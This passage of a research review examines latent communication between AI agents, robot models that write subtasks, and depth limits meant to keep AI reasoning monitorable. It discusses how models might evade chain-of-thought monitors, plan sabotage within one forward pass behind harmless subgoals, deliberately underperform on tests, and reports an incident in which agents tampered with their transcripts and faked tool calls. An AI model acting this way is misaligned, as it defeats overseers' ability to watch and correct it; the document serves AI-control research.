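Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether the receiving agent uses the content of a hidden message. They replaced the message with one of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem. On 60 competition mathematics problems, LatentMAS messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. The remaining 6.7 points came from content specific to the problem. For Qwen3-8B, on 40 problems, such content accounted for 1.9 of the 10 points gained. These figures are imprecise because there were so few problems, but they suggest that better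 scores with hidden messages don't always come from communication.

### Connecting different models

Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a learned translation, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a fuser, to do this translation. Both models read the question, and the fuser uses the sender's cache to adjust the receiver's before the receiver answers.

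With two models of about half a billion parameters each, fusing the caches gave an average accuracy of 48.0% on four sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 42.6% when the sender wrote a message. On one set, each question took 0.40 seconds with the fuser and 1.52 seconds with a written message. The sender took about 1.3 seconds to write its message, which averaged 80 tokens, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

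When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, average accuracy was still 46.4%, so using a different model added only about 1.5 points. The fuser had also trained on 500,000 examples, while the text team had no extra training. The models were very small and gave short answers, so the result is weak evidence about agents on a long task.

Cache-to-Cache also adds little depth. Its fuser pairs the two models' layers in order, starting from the top, so a single exchange lengthens the hidden chain by little more than the fuser's own layers. A depth limit could therefore allow some hidden messages and keep part of their speed.

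Other designs give up that advantage. In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team exchanges hidden states over several rounds before it answers. Compared with a team that exchanged text for the same number of rounds, it was 1.2 times as fast and used 35% fewer tokens with one round, and was 2.4 times as fast and used 76% fewer tokens with three. However, each additional round lengthens the chain of hidden computation.

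### When each agent has read something different

Communication matters more when no agent has all the information. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. Three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 120,000 tokens in all, and reported to a fourth, which answered the question.

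Sending full caches was impractical. Qwen3-8B's cache takes 144 KiB per token, so 120,000 tokens would need about 16.5 GiB. That many tokens would also fill the receiver's context and leave too little room for an answer. Rossi and colleagues' system, CacheBack, instead gives the readers the question and sends only the parts of their context that receive the most attention from the question.

| Model | Accuracy, text → CacheBack (%) | Median seconds, text → CacheBack |
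|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.7 → 55.3 | 612 → 192 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.7 → 59.3 | 1,537 → 193 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0 → 59.3 | 603 → 201 |

These are the largest gains over text teams of the same size in any of these comparisons, but they come from only 50 questions, and Rossi and colleagues chose the best compression setting for each model. The text teams probably did worse because summaries leave out information the receiver needs. By their measure, Qwen's text messages kept 89.5% of that information and CacheBack kept 95.8%. Small losses add up because an answer counted only if every part was right. If each of five facts independently had those chances of getting through, all five would arrive 57% of the time with text and 81% with CacheBack.

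But much of what CacheBack sends could be text. Rossi and colleagues point out that it could send each selected piece of a document as its token's ID number. Only the vectors from the readers' latent steps can't be sent this way. A text-only team could therefore copy much of the method by having readers quote relevant passages instead of summarizing them. Comparing CacheBack with a team that quotes would give a better estimate of how much the text-only rule reduces performance.

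*Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also shrinks the caches that agents exchange, by keeping only part of what each agent adds. It extends hidden handoffs to models that carry a recurrent state from token to token in addition to a cache, and a rule that mentioned only caches would not cover that state.

### Weights that change during the task

An agent can also store hidden information in its own weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. To remember earlier text, it trains on that text as it goes. After every 1,000 tokens, it measures how well it predicted them and adjusts its weights:

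new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the 1,000 tokens

Only the last quarter of the model's blocks change. When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own text after each batch of 1,000 tokens.

Developers first run the same updates on training texts and adjust the model's starting weights so that the updates help as much as possible. This requires gradients of gradients, because the updates use gradients. At 3 billion parameters, the model performed as well as one with ordinary full attention as texts grew longer, and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

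In a 60-layer model of this kind, updates would change the weights of the last 15 layers. Each update depends on the previous weights through up to 15 layers of computation forward and 15 backward, so 128 updates over 128,000 tokens could form a chain of about 3,840 layers, or 64 ordinary passes. A full-bandwidth transformer could reach 128,000 passes over the same text.

Redwood Research counts such updates toward depth but considers the question open. The argument for counting them is that a model could in principle learn to use its weights to pass information from late layers to early ones, and this is hard to rule out for a given design. In Tandon and colleagues' design, an update can carry information back only as far as the last quarter of the blocks, which narrows this channel.

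The argument for an exemption is strongest for dynamic evaluation, a simple method in which a model keeps learning to predict the text it is reading. Training never rewards the model for storing useful thoughts in its weights, so it may never learn to do so. Redwood Research would not exempt Tandon and colleagues' method, because its preparation directly optimizes what the model stores.

Training between tasks doesn't count, even if it uses text from the agents' earlier work, because Redwood Research treats it as separate from the system's reasoning. That separation is less clear for a team that works for weeks and updates its models' weights every night. One alternative definition would ignore hidden loops that run only daily or weekly, but would still count the payment team's memory, which the workers update 20 times a day.

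### Counting all the hidden computation

Depth also doesn't measure how many agents take part. If the planner sends hidden states to 1,000 workers instead of two, and they all work at once, the longest chain in a round stays the same length. But the team can examine far more of the code, or far more ways to sabotage it, without writing anything down.

Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure, the largest amount of computation done by any group of models that interact without readable text. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

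A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, at about two operations per parameter. Processing a full context of 131,072 tokens then takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 131,072 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. All of this counts as one hidden computation, even in an ordinary transformer, because the last token can draw on the hidden states of every earlier token. The table assumes that each agent fills its context once and takes 40 latent steps, which add very little to the total.

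| Team in one round | Longest hidden chain | Largest hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and 2 workers, text messages | 40 passes | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Planner and 2 workers, hidden messages | 80 passes | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Planner and 1,000 workers, text messages | 40 passes | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Planner and 1,000 workers, hidden messages | 80 passes | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Switching the large team from text to hidden messages doubles its depth but multiplies its largest hidden computation by about 1,000. Redwood Research thinks this switch is worth avoiding even if developers already use models with long hidden chains. Such models may take a lot of research to build but be easy to connect afterwards.

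The measure works poorly as a fixed limit because it rises in proportion to model size. A model with ten times as many active parameters would have ten times the total, even if it reasoned entirely in text. The measure also doesn't account for order, so a long plan and many short, independent calculations can have the same total. Developers would need to report both figures.

### Rules in the agent framework

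The program that runs a team, called an agent framework, controls what passes between agents. It could require text at four points:

- **Goals:** Each agent starts with an empty cache and a written goal.
- **Handoffs:** Agents can send each other only text, up to a maximum length.
- **Tool calls:** The framework rejects any call that doesn't come with a written subgoal.
- **Memory:** The long-term memory accepts only text, and each new agent starts with the original weights.

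The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, already use text. Teams that reach their models through an ordinary online service mostly have to follow the handoff rule, because the service accepts text and gives customers no way to insert a cache. LatentMAS needs direct access to the model's software, which these customers lack. However, the company that runs the service has that access, and some services return encrypted items that customers can pass back but not read, as Codex does when it shortens a conversation.

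These rules stop hidden chains from joining across agents, but they don't restrict what happens inside a call. If the payment team's agents take 40 latent steps per turn, written handoffs reduce the day's longest chain from 1,600 passes to 40, and the framework can't shorten it further. A full-bandwidth transformer that writes 10,000 tokens in one call could still build a chain of 10,000 passes.

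The framework could force a reset by ending each call after 500 tokens and starting the next from the text alone, which would limit that chain to 500 passes. This works only if the service also discards its cache between calls, but services often keep it to avoid processing the same text twice.

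## Robots that name a subtask in words before acting

Some robots already work under rules like those an agent framework could impose. They first write a short subtask in English, such as "pick up the plate", then turn it into about a second of movement through numerical computation that nobody can read. Researchers have changed or removed the text to see whether the robots' movements follow it.

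Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a language model that also takes in camera images and has learned to output movements.

### Hi Robot and π0.5

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built two of the clearest examples. The first, *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), uses two models of nearly identical design. The high-level model reads the user's request and the camera images and writes a command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The low-level model receives this command in place of the request, along with the images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The high-level model writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. The skills in its training data generally last one to three seconds.

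The high-level model can also produce remarks for the user, for instance to confirm a correction. The software reads these remarks aloud but deletes them from the command before passing it to the low-level model, so they cannot affect the movement.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use one model for both steps. When a user asks it to clean a kitchen, it writes a subtask and then computes 50 target positions. The robot follows these at 50 per second, so a burst lasts one second. The model writes subtasks less often than it computes bursts. In simplified notation, the design is:

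P(subtask, movement | scene, request) = P(subtask | scene, request) × P(movement | scene, subtask)

The last term doesn't contain the request. The movement step receives "pick up the plate" but not "clean the kitchen", so a plan for the rest of the kitchen can affect the arms' movements only through the subtask.

This design also puts a firm limit on hidden computation. For each burst, the main network processes the scene and the subtask. A smaller network, the action expert, then turns random numbers into movements in ten steps, each starting from the previous result. The hidden chain is therefore about eleven passes long, mostly through the small network. The next burst starts from new images, not from stored hidden states, so the chain doesn't grow during a 15-minute cleaning job of about 900 bursts.

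### Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Helix

Google DeepMind's robots write subtasks at several levels of detail. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. A planning model checks the weather forecast and writes "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes into single motions such as "move the gripper to the left".

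The action model adds this text to its instruction, so it can still follow the instruction when its own written step calls for something else. π0.5 can't do this because the subtask replaces the instruction in the action model's input, although it could still ignore the subtask and act on the images alone.

In Figure's *Helix*, a slow model with 7 billion parameters reads the user's command and the camera images, then passes a single list of numbers, rather than a written subtask, to a fast model with 80 million parameters. The fast model uses the most recent list to move the robot's upper body.

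| System | What the movement step receives | How often it changes | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | A written command | Every second, or when the user speaks | Short bursts |
| π0.5 | A written subtask | Less often than each burst | One-second bursts at 50 positions per second |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | The instruction plus written steps | Every few seconds for each step | Continues between written steps |
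| Helix | A list of internal numbers | 7 to 9 times a second | 200 updates per second |

Figure trained the two models together by running gradients from the fast one back through the list, so the list would fail Redwood Research's test for a readable checkpoint. But Helix may still have little hidden depth. Figure says each new list depends on the current image, the robot's position and the user's command, not on the previous list. The chain of hidden computation would then be one pass through each model. A limit on depth alone would allow Helix, so a developer who wants readable subgoals has to require them separately.

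Newer systems still differ on this point. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) followed in April. The Decoder reports that it takes written subtasks along with pictures of what the next stage should look like, which a second model generates as the robot works. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2, whose planner hands movement to a separate model. Helix 02 adds a third layer for balance, but its fast model still works from the slow model's internal numbers, according to *Introducing Helix 02*, Alex Knowledge Base's notes on Figure's own account.

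### What the written subtask adds

Shi and colleagues compared Hi Robot with a single model that trained on the same examples but produced movements directly from the request. When a user asked for only the yellowish things on a table to be cleared, the single model often cleared everything, while Hi Robot checked the request again each time it wrote a command. When a human expert wrote the commands, the low-level model carried them out almost flawlessly. Most of Hi Robot's failures therefore came from choosing the wrong subtask, an error that a person could notice by reading the text.

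Instruction accuracy, the share of commands that fit both the request and the scene, was over 40% higher with Hi Robot's own planner than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o writing the commands. GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data and sometimes wrote commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle".

Black and colleagues tested versions of π0.5 with different planning steps on four household chores, with about ten attempts per chore. The full model did best, even better than a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best automatic version wrote no subtasks while working but had learned to predict them in training. A version without that training did significantly worse, and one that used GPT-4 to choose subtasks did worst.

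Much of the benefit therefore comes from training the model to name subtasks rather than from having it name them while acting. The second-best version is the full π0.5 model with the user's request fed directly to the movement step. This makes the checkpoint easy to remove, since anyone running the model could skip the written subtask and lose only part of its benefit.

In Google DeepMind's tests, letting the action model write before acting clearly improved its progress on tasks with several steps. On longer tasks, it still made at most 44% progress on its own, compared with nearly 80% on many tasks when a separate planner wrote its instructions. Replacing a general-purpose planner with one trained for robotics cut failures from 44.5% to 22%, mainly because planning failures fell from 25.5% to 9%. Another 9% were failures to carry out a subtask, which a person could not have predicted from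 reading the plan.

### The cost in response time

The main argument for leaving text out is speed. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must "also think fast", and a model that writes one token at a time delays the robot. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which robot models that wrote out their reasoning ran 0.3 to 0.5 times a second, compared with 3 to 4 times for the same design without written reasoning.

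Several recent systems therefore replace the text:

- *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) uses a few tokens that represent visual evidence. Each step takes 0.367 seconds, compared with 8.377 for a model that reasons in writing.
- Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, compress the plan into latent steps and report delays up to 89.3% shorter than those of robot models that reason in text. It is possible to translate these latent steps into words, but the robot acts on the latent plan itself.
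- *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) also moves the reasoning into latent steps to save time.

These systems change several things at once, so it is hard to tell what the text itself contributed. Lu and colleagues isolated its effect by training three versions of the same model. The first did not learn to write reasoning. The second wrote its reasoning before acting, and the part that controls movement could read it. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same text, but the part that controls movement could not read what it wrote for the current step. The table gives success rates in percent, except for driving, which has its own score.

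| Test | No reasoning | Movement reads the text | TacitVLA | Delay in milliseconds, text read → TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (handling objects in altered scenes) | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 495 → 147 |
| Simulated driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 269 → 127 |
| RoboMME (counting tasks) | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 220 → 127 |
| RMBench (memory tasks) | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 236–294 → 169–171 |

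Training the model to write its reasoning improved results on every test, but letting the part that controls movement read the current text added almost nothing. This is stronger evidence than the π0.5 comparison, in which writing subtasks did help, because Black and colleagues removed the text from a model that had learned to rely on it. That may have exaggerated the drop in performance.

Text mattered much more as memory. In one RMBench task, the robot has to press a button a set number of times, and only its list of past subtasks records how many times it has done so. The version without reasoning, which also lacked this list, succeeded 7.7% of the time, while the other two versions succeeded 73.3% and 74.3% of the time. TacitVLA writes each entry while the robot is moving, so the text is ready for the next step without causing a delay.

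Short subtasks also take much less time to write than long explanations. On RMBench, writing the next subtask took 66 to 120 milliseconds. On LIBERO-Plus, a model built on the same language model needed about 350 milliseconds to describe the scene and state a plan. That was too slow, because the robot needed new movements every 250 milliseconds. A robot that moves in one-second bursts, like π0.5, would have time for either kind of text.

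A planner can also work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes. But the plan may then be based on an image that is already out of date.

### Whether the words govern the movement

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before each burst of ten movements. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the robot could identify its task only from language. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

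| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks, so the text does influence the movement. The researchers had predicted a stronger effect, with success coming within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it fell 38 points short.

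The second row is less encouraging for monitoring a robot by reading its reasoning. The text named the wrong objects at every step, yet the robot still completed the original task in about three-quarters of the attempts, so a monitor relying on the text would have expected the wrong behavior. The test may understate the text's influence, though, because many of the replacement objects weren't in the scene. Although a robot can't follow a command to turn on a box of cream cheese, it might follow a wrong command that made sense.

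Other models depend on their text to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA received reasoning that described a different task from its instruction. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. Changing or deleting the written plan also lowered CoTinyVLA's success rate. In an earlier test, people corrected a robot's reasoning once per attempt, which raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

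### Commands and descriptions

A written subtask is a binding command if it is the movement step's only source for the goal, as in Hi Robot and π0.5. TacitVLA could write its reasoning for a person to read while the robot acts, but that text would only describe the current movement, which would be the same without it. On tasks that use the text as memory, it is also an input to later movements.

The words alone don't show whether they control the robot's movement. A developer can find out by checking what the movement step receives, or by changing the subtask and seeing whether the movement changes. Models that read both an instruction and their own reasoning need the second test, because either text could be controlling the movement.

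A robot may not do what its command says, even when the command is binding. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how the physical result of a robot's actions can differ from its written plan, and proposes checking that the two match as the robot works. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that a match isn't enough, because a robot can do what it wrote for reasons that the text leaves out or gets wrong. They rewarded a model for reasoning that fit the scene and followed from one step to the next. On a synthetic test of rare situations, the model responded to changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. This makes the reasoning more useful, but it is only indirect evidence that the text gives the real reasons for an action.

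### From robots to software agents

Software agents could separate their inputs the way π0.5 does. To make each command depend on the written subgoal, a framework could pass the subgoal to a fresh model call that sees neither the original goal nor any earlier hidden states, and use the command it chooses. If the framework only rejects commands that lack a written subgoal, the subgoal may just describe the command, because the model writing it has already read the whole task and can choose the command for other reasons. Developers could test the separation by changing the subgoal and checking whether the command changes with it.

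Delays are also less of a problem for software agents. A delay of a tenth of a second matters for a robot arm that needs new movements four times a second, but hardly matters for a coding agent that waits a minute for its tests to finish.

Software agents lack the safety that a robot arm gets from short, visible movements. The arm can break a plate in one second, but a person in the room can see this and stop the next movement. A single tool call can delete a database or send a payment before anyone has read the subgoal. Self-driving cars are closer to software agents, since one second of driving can do permanent harm. The framework for a software agent should require a checkpoint before any call with lasting effects, rather than every second, and hold the most dangerous calls until a monitor has read the subgoal.

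Software subgoals also tend to leave more choices open than robot subgoals such as "pick up the plate," which allows only a few sensible movements. "Fix the payment bug" allows thousands of different edits. The part of a robot that carries out the subtask has mostly learned short physical skills. In a software agent, that part would probably be a full language model, which could guess the larger goal from the files it reads and make its own plans. A written subgoal would constrain a software agent as tightly as a robot only if the subgoal were very specific and the model carrying it out had access to little else.

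## How much a model can do without writing

A limit on hidden depth is useful only if a model can do little within it. If a software agent could plan a small act of sabotage in one forward pass, it could write a harmless subgoal after every pass and never reveal the plan. Researchers estimate how much a model can do in one pass by giving it tasks and forbidding written reasoning. Scores on these tests have risen quickly, even though leading models have about as many layers as leading models did six years ago.

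### Measuring ability in human minutes

The no-chain-of-thought time horizon expresses this ability as human working time. Researchers collect tasks of different lengths, estimate how long each takes a person, and make the model answer at once. They then usually fit an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, such as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With invented values of *h* = 4 minutes and *b* = 1, a model would complete 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks. So a model can sometimes complete tasks well beyond its horizon, which matters for sabotage because one silent success in five attempts could be enough.

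In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without chain of thought, and found that this horizon had been doubling every nine months. In June 2026, Ward and colleagues published a slower estimate of roughly one doubling a year. Over four years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 40 and the second by about 16.

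Estimates of how much a model can do without writing depend on whose working time the researchers use. A problem that takes a strong student four minutes might take someone else 20, so Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes isn't directly comparable to the 40 minutes that AISI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the problem in the prompt can also raise scores.

### More layers, or better use of them

One of the researchers behind the June study gives a tentative estimate of the effect of depth in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post on looped models. A model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that ratio held at every depth, the relationship would be:

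horizon ∝ layers^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ layers^2.6

Twice as many layers would then give about six times the horizon.

The estimate comes from open-weight models, and according to the post, the experiments had several confounders and the precise number is uncertain. Model size could easily be one of the confounders. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows with the fourth root of a model's active parameters, so a typical model with 1.3 times the layers has 1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9 times the active parameters. Much of the longer horizon might come from those extra parameters.

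Depth also can't explain most of the improvement over time. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) point out that frontier models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did in 2020. Since then, developers have increased model size and training data by orders of magnitude.

A model can also improve by making better use of the layers it has. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in a typical transformer contribute very little, and they distinguish the number of layers from computational depth, meaning the number of layers that influence the prediction. To estimate it, they take the hidden state after each layer and convert it straight into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. They compare each of these early predictions, *q*ₗ, with the final one, *p*, using a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (the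 Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL). They find the layer where the two differ most, *l*\*, and then look for the first later layer where the difference has almost vanished:

computational depth = the smallest *l* > *l*\* with KL(*p* ‖ *q*ₗ) ≤ ε

where ε is a small threshold. A model with 100 layers that settles on its prediction at layer 60 would have a computational depth of 60 by this measure. If better training delayed that point to layer 90, the model would be using more of its layers for serial work, but its opaque serial depth would be unchanged, because that measure counts idle layers too.

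Vegesna and Dahal use two techniques to get useful computation from more layers. One adds layers partway through training. The other regularly feeds the output of an earlier layer into later layers, which keeps them from drifting toward having no effect. With the second technique, small language models of a fixed width kept improving with depth up to 128 layers.

Ability may also rise in jumps as depth grows. Vegesna and Dahal trained networks of different depths to steer a simulated humanoid through a maze. The humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal when the network had four layers, walked upright when it had 16, and folded itself over a wall when it had 256. This is only weak evidence about language models, because these networks control a body rather than produce text. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a smooth trend will always predict what a deeper model can do.

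### OpenAI's study of what changes monitorability

OpenAI's November 2026 study looked at how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect two proxies for monitorability: how able a model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what appears in its chain of thought (controllability). With enough of either ability, a model can escape a monitor, by not writing its reasoning down or by writing something else.

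Better pretraining and some architectural changes raise the first measure, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

A depth limit affects only one of these four factors, architecture, and restricts only the changes that add serial steps. It doesn't affect controllability or pretraining, and pretraining may be the larger problem. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's greater ability without writing to general gains in capability rather than to its recurrent depth.

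### The link with pretraining loss

OpenAI measures the quality of pretraining by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(correct token | earlier tokens)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers measure this on the base model, before reinforcement learning.

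Lower loss should plausibly help a model answer without writing, because during pretraining the model has to predict each token in a single pass, without writing out steps first. If a text gives a calculation and then its result, with no steps in between, the model can predict the result reliably only by doing the calculation in its layers or by having memorized it, so training that lowers loss directly rewards hidden computation.

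*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently led to finished models that could do more without writing. draganover asks every frontier company to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, gives some of the post's figures. It reports a straight-line relationship that implies exponential growth in ability, and a check on 25 open-weight models. The post estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model could do tasks that take people 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and that models will reach an hour in 2027 if the trend continues. These numbers are secondhand, but even the low end of the range is several times Greenblatt's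 estimate for Opus 4.5, if the two tests are at all comparable.

A correlation between models doesn't show that loss is the only cause, and OpenAI's history suggests it isn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, followed by a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. A horizon that doubled every year would have grown about sevenfold during the flat period. If OpenAI's models kept pace with that trend, something other than loss must have improved them. The flat period may also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

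In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Because the index measures general capability, the percentage could be quite different for tasks done without written reasoning. Still, the result makes it unlikely that holding perplexity constant would completely stop growth in what models can do without writing.

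### The same limit permits more each year

If models become more capable while their depth stays the same, they can gradually do more without writing under a fixed depth limit. The table starts from Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes in late 2025 and shows how much the horizon of a single pass would grow at each of the two rates.

| Years later | Doubling every year | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
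| 0 | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 1 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2 | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 3 | 28 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 4 | 56 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |

A rule that allows one pass between written subgoals would permit all of this. In 2025, it would have limited an agent's hidden work to problems that take a person a few minutes. By the last entry in the table, the same rule would let the agent do mathematical work that takes a person an hour or two before writing each subgoal.

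A regulator could try to keep hidden ability constant by lowering the limit. If the estimate of 1.3 times the layers per doubling were accurate and worked in reverse, developers would have to remove about 23% of the layers each time the horizon doubled. After four doublings, a model that started with 100 layers would have about 35.

Such cuts would make training much less efficient. Vegesna and Dahal found that their deeper models matched standard ones with 1.6 times less training computation at 10²⁰ operations, and they project 3.1 times less at 10²⁶. If computation for leading models grows fivefold a year, a 3.1-fold saving equals about eight months of growth. Developers would lose roughly that much by staying at today's depth, and presumably more by going down to 35 layers. However, the projection spans a millionfold increase in computation, and some of the saving may come from techniques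 that would also help a shallower model.

### How low a limit has to be

Fabien Roger, who ran the paraphrasing experiments described earlier, has proposed a generous threshold for deciding whether an AI system relies mainly on text. As *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains, no path of more than 100,000 serial operations should bypass a format made mostly of words or pieces of words. The words have to make sense to at least some people, but they don't have to be faithful. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so the threshold allows about 250 passes in a row.

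Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind offer little protection. He asked experts in circuit complexity about systems that do long stretches of hidden work between tokens. So far, they agree that limiting a circuit's depth helps only if the limit is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound" and compares it to claiming to monitor a chain of thought without giving error rates. The post interprets this as hundreds of layers, because existing models need more than 100 serial operations per pass.

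Roger and Irving are partly answering different questions. Roger's threshold separates systems that think mainly in text from those that don't, but a system that thinks mainly in text can still be dangerous. Irving asks whether the limit prevents anything.

The threshold also depends on how one counts operations. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula gives it a depth of 96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 8,064, about 20 times Roger's figure. By this count, 100,000 operations would allow only 12 passes. The table shows what different allowances would mean if the horizon really doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers.

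| Passes of GPT-3 | Layers in a row | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | None |
| 2 | 192 | 6 times |
| 12 | 1,152 | About 700 times |
| 250 | 24,000 | About 2 million times |

The last two rows are far outside the range of any measurement, so they are not reliable as literal estimates. Repeating the same layers also helps less than adding new ones. Huginn stopped improving on some tests by 16 loops, and Ouro did best with about four. Allowing 250 passes may be mostly harmless today because no known model could make good use of them, but better training could change that and make the limit ineffective as a protection.

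The second row supports Irving's view. If doubling the layers lets a model do anywhere near six times as much without writing, then the difference between 100 and 200 layers matters, and a limit of several hundred layers is loose.

How strict the limit should be also depends on how much hidden reasoning a model needs to evade its monitors. Joey Yudelson roughly estimates from time horizons that 6 to 8 times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. By the 1.3 rule, that many layers would double the time horizon seven or eight times. Evasion would then grow far more slowly than the horizon, which favors a less strict limit than Irving's. At present rates, though, better training alone would bring that many doublings of the horizon in five to eight years. By Sheffield and colleagues'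 count, Roger's threshold of 100,000 operations is about six times the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text, so it would let developers increase depth nearly sixfold at once.

The Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents tampered with their own transcripts, some by faking tool calls, is a reason to set the limit lower. The post's author used to think that a model would need to form a full plan in its hidden states for getting around its monitors. After the incident, the author concluded that it may only need enough hidden reasoning to find a way to fake tool calls, which could then let it think unobserved. A commenter objected that the surrounding chain of thought would still give the model away. The author replied that a model with enough control over its reasoning could leave the chain of thought empty and reason inside the tool call that it hides.

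The author doubts that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could devise a robust way to fake tool calls, but thinks one with 10 or 20 times the depth might. This is a guess, and it assumes that models don't get better at using the depth they have. For now, a limit of about twice today's depth seems easier to defend than 250 passes or a limit far below the depth of existing models, but only if developers keep testing what models can do within it.

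### Limiting ability or limiting depth

Limiting hidden ability directly might be better than limiting depth, which matters only because of what models can do with it. A time horizon measures this ability and reflects every cause of improvement, including better data, lower loss and layers that do more work. It also avoids disputes about which operations count toward depth and which normalization steps are too simple to matter. A rule could require closer monitoring once a model's horizon passes 30 minutes.

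But developers can measure a horizon only after they have trained a model, when they have spent the money and have a strong reason to release it. A model that deliberately fails, or one that researchers haven't prompted well, will also look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Performance on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to how well a model can plan sabotage.

According to Barlark, outside researchers can't always turn off a model's written reasoning through a company's public service. The December analysis excluded results for Claude models that reasoned in more than 10% of samples, and it marked any remaining sample with reasoning as wrong. This keeps written reasoning from raising the score, but it may understate a model's ability, because a sample with reasoning counts as wrong even if the model could have answered without it.

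A depth calculation has none of these problems. Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers can do it before training begins, and that effort or deception by the model doesn't change the result. Its errors are also safer, because it gives an upper bound on what a model can do, whereas a test of ability gives only a lower bound.

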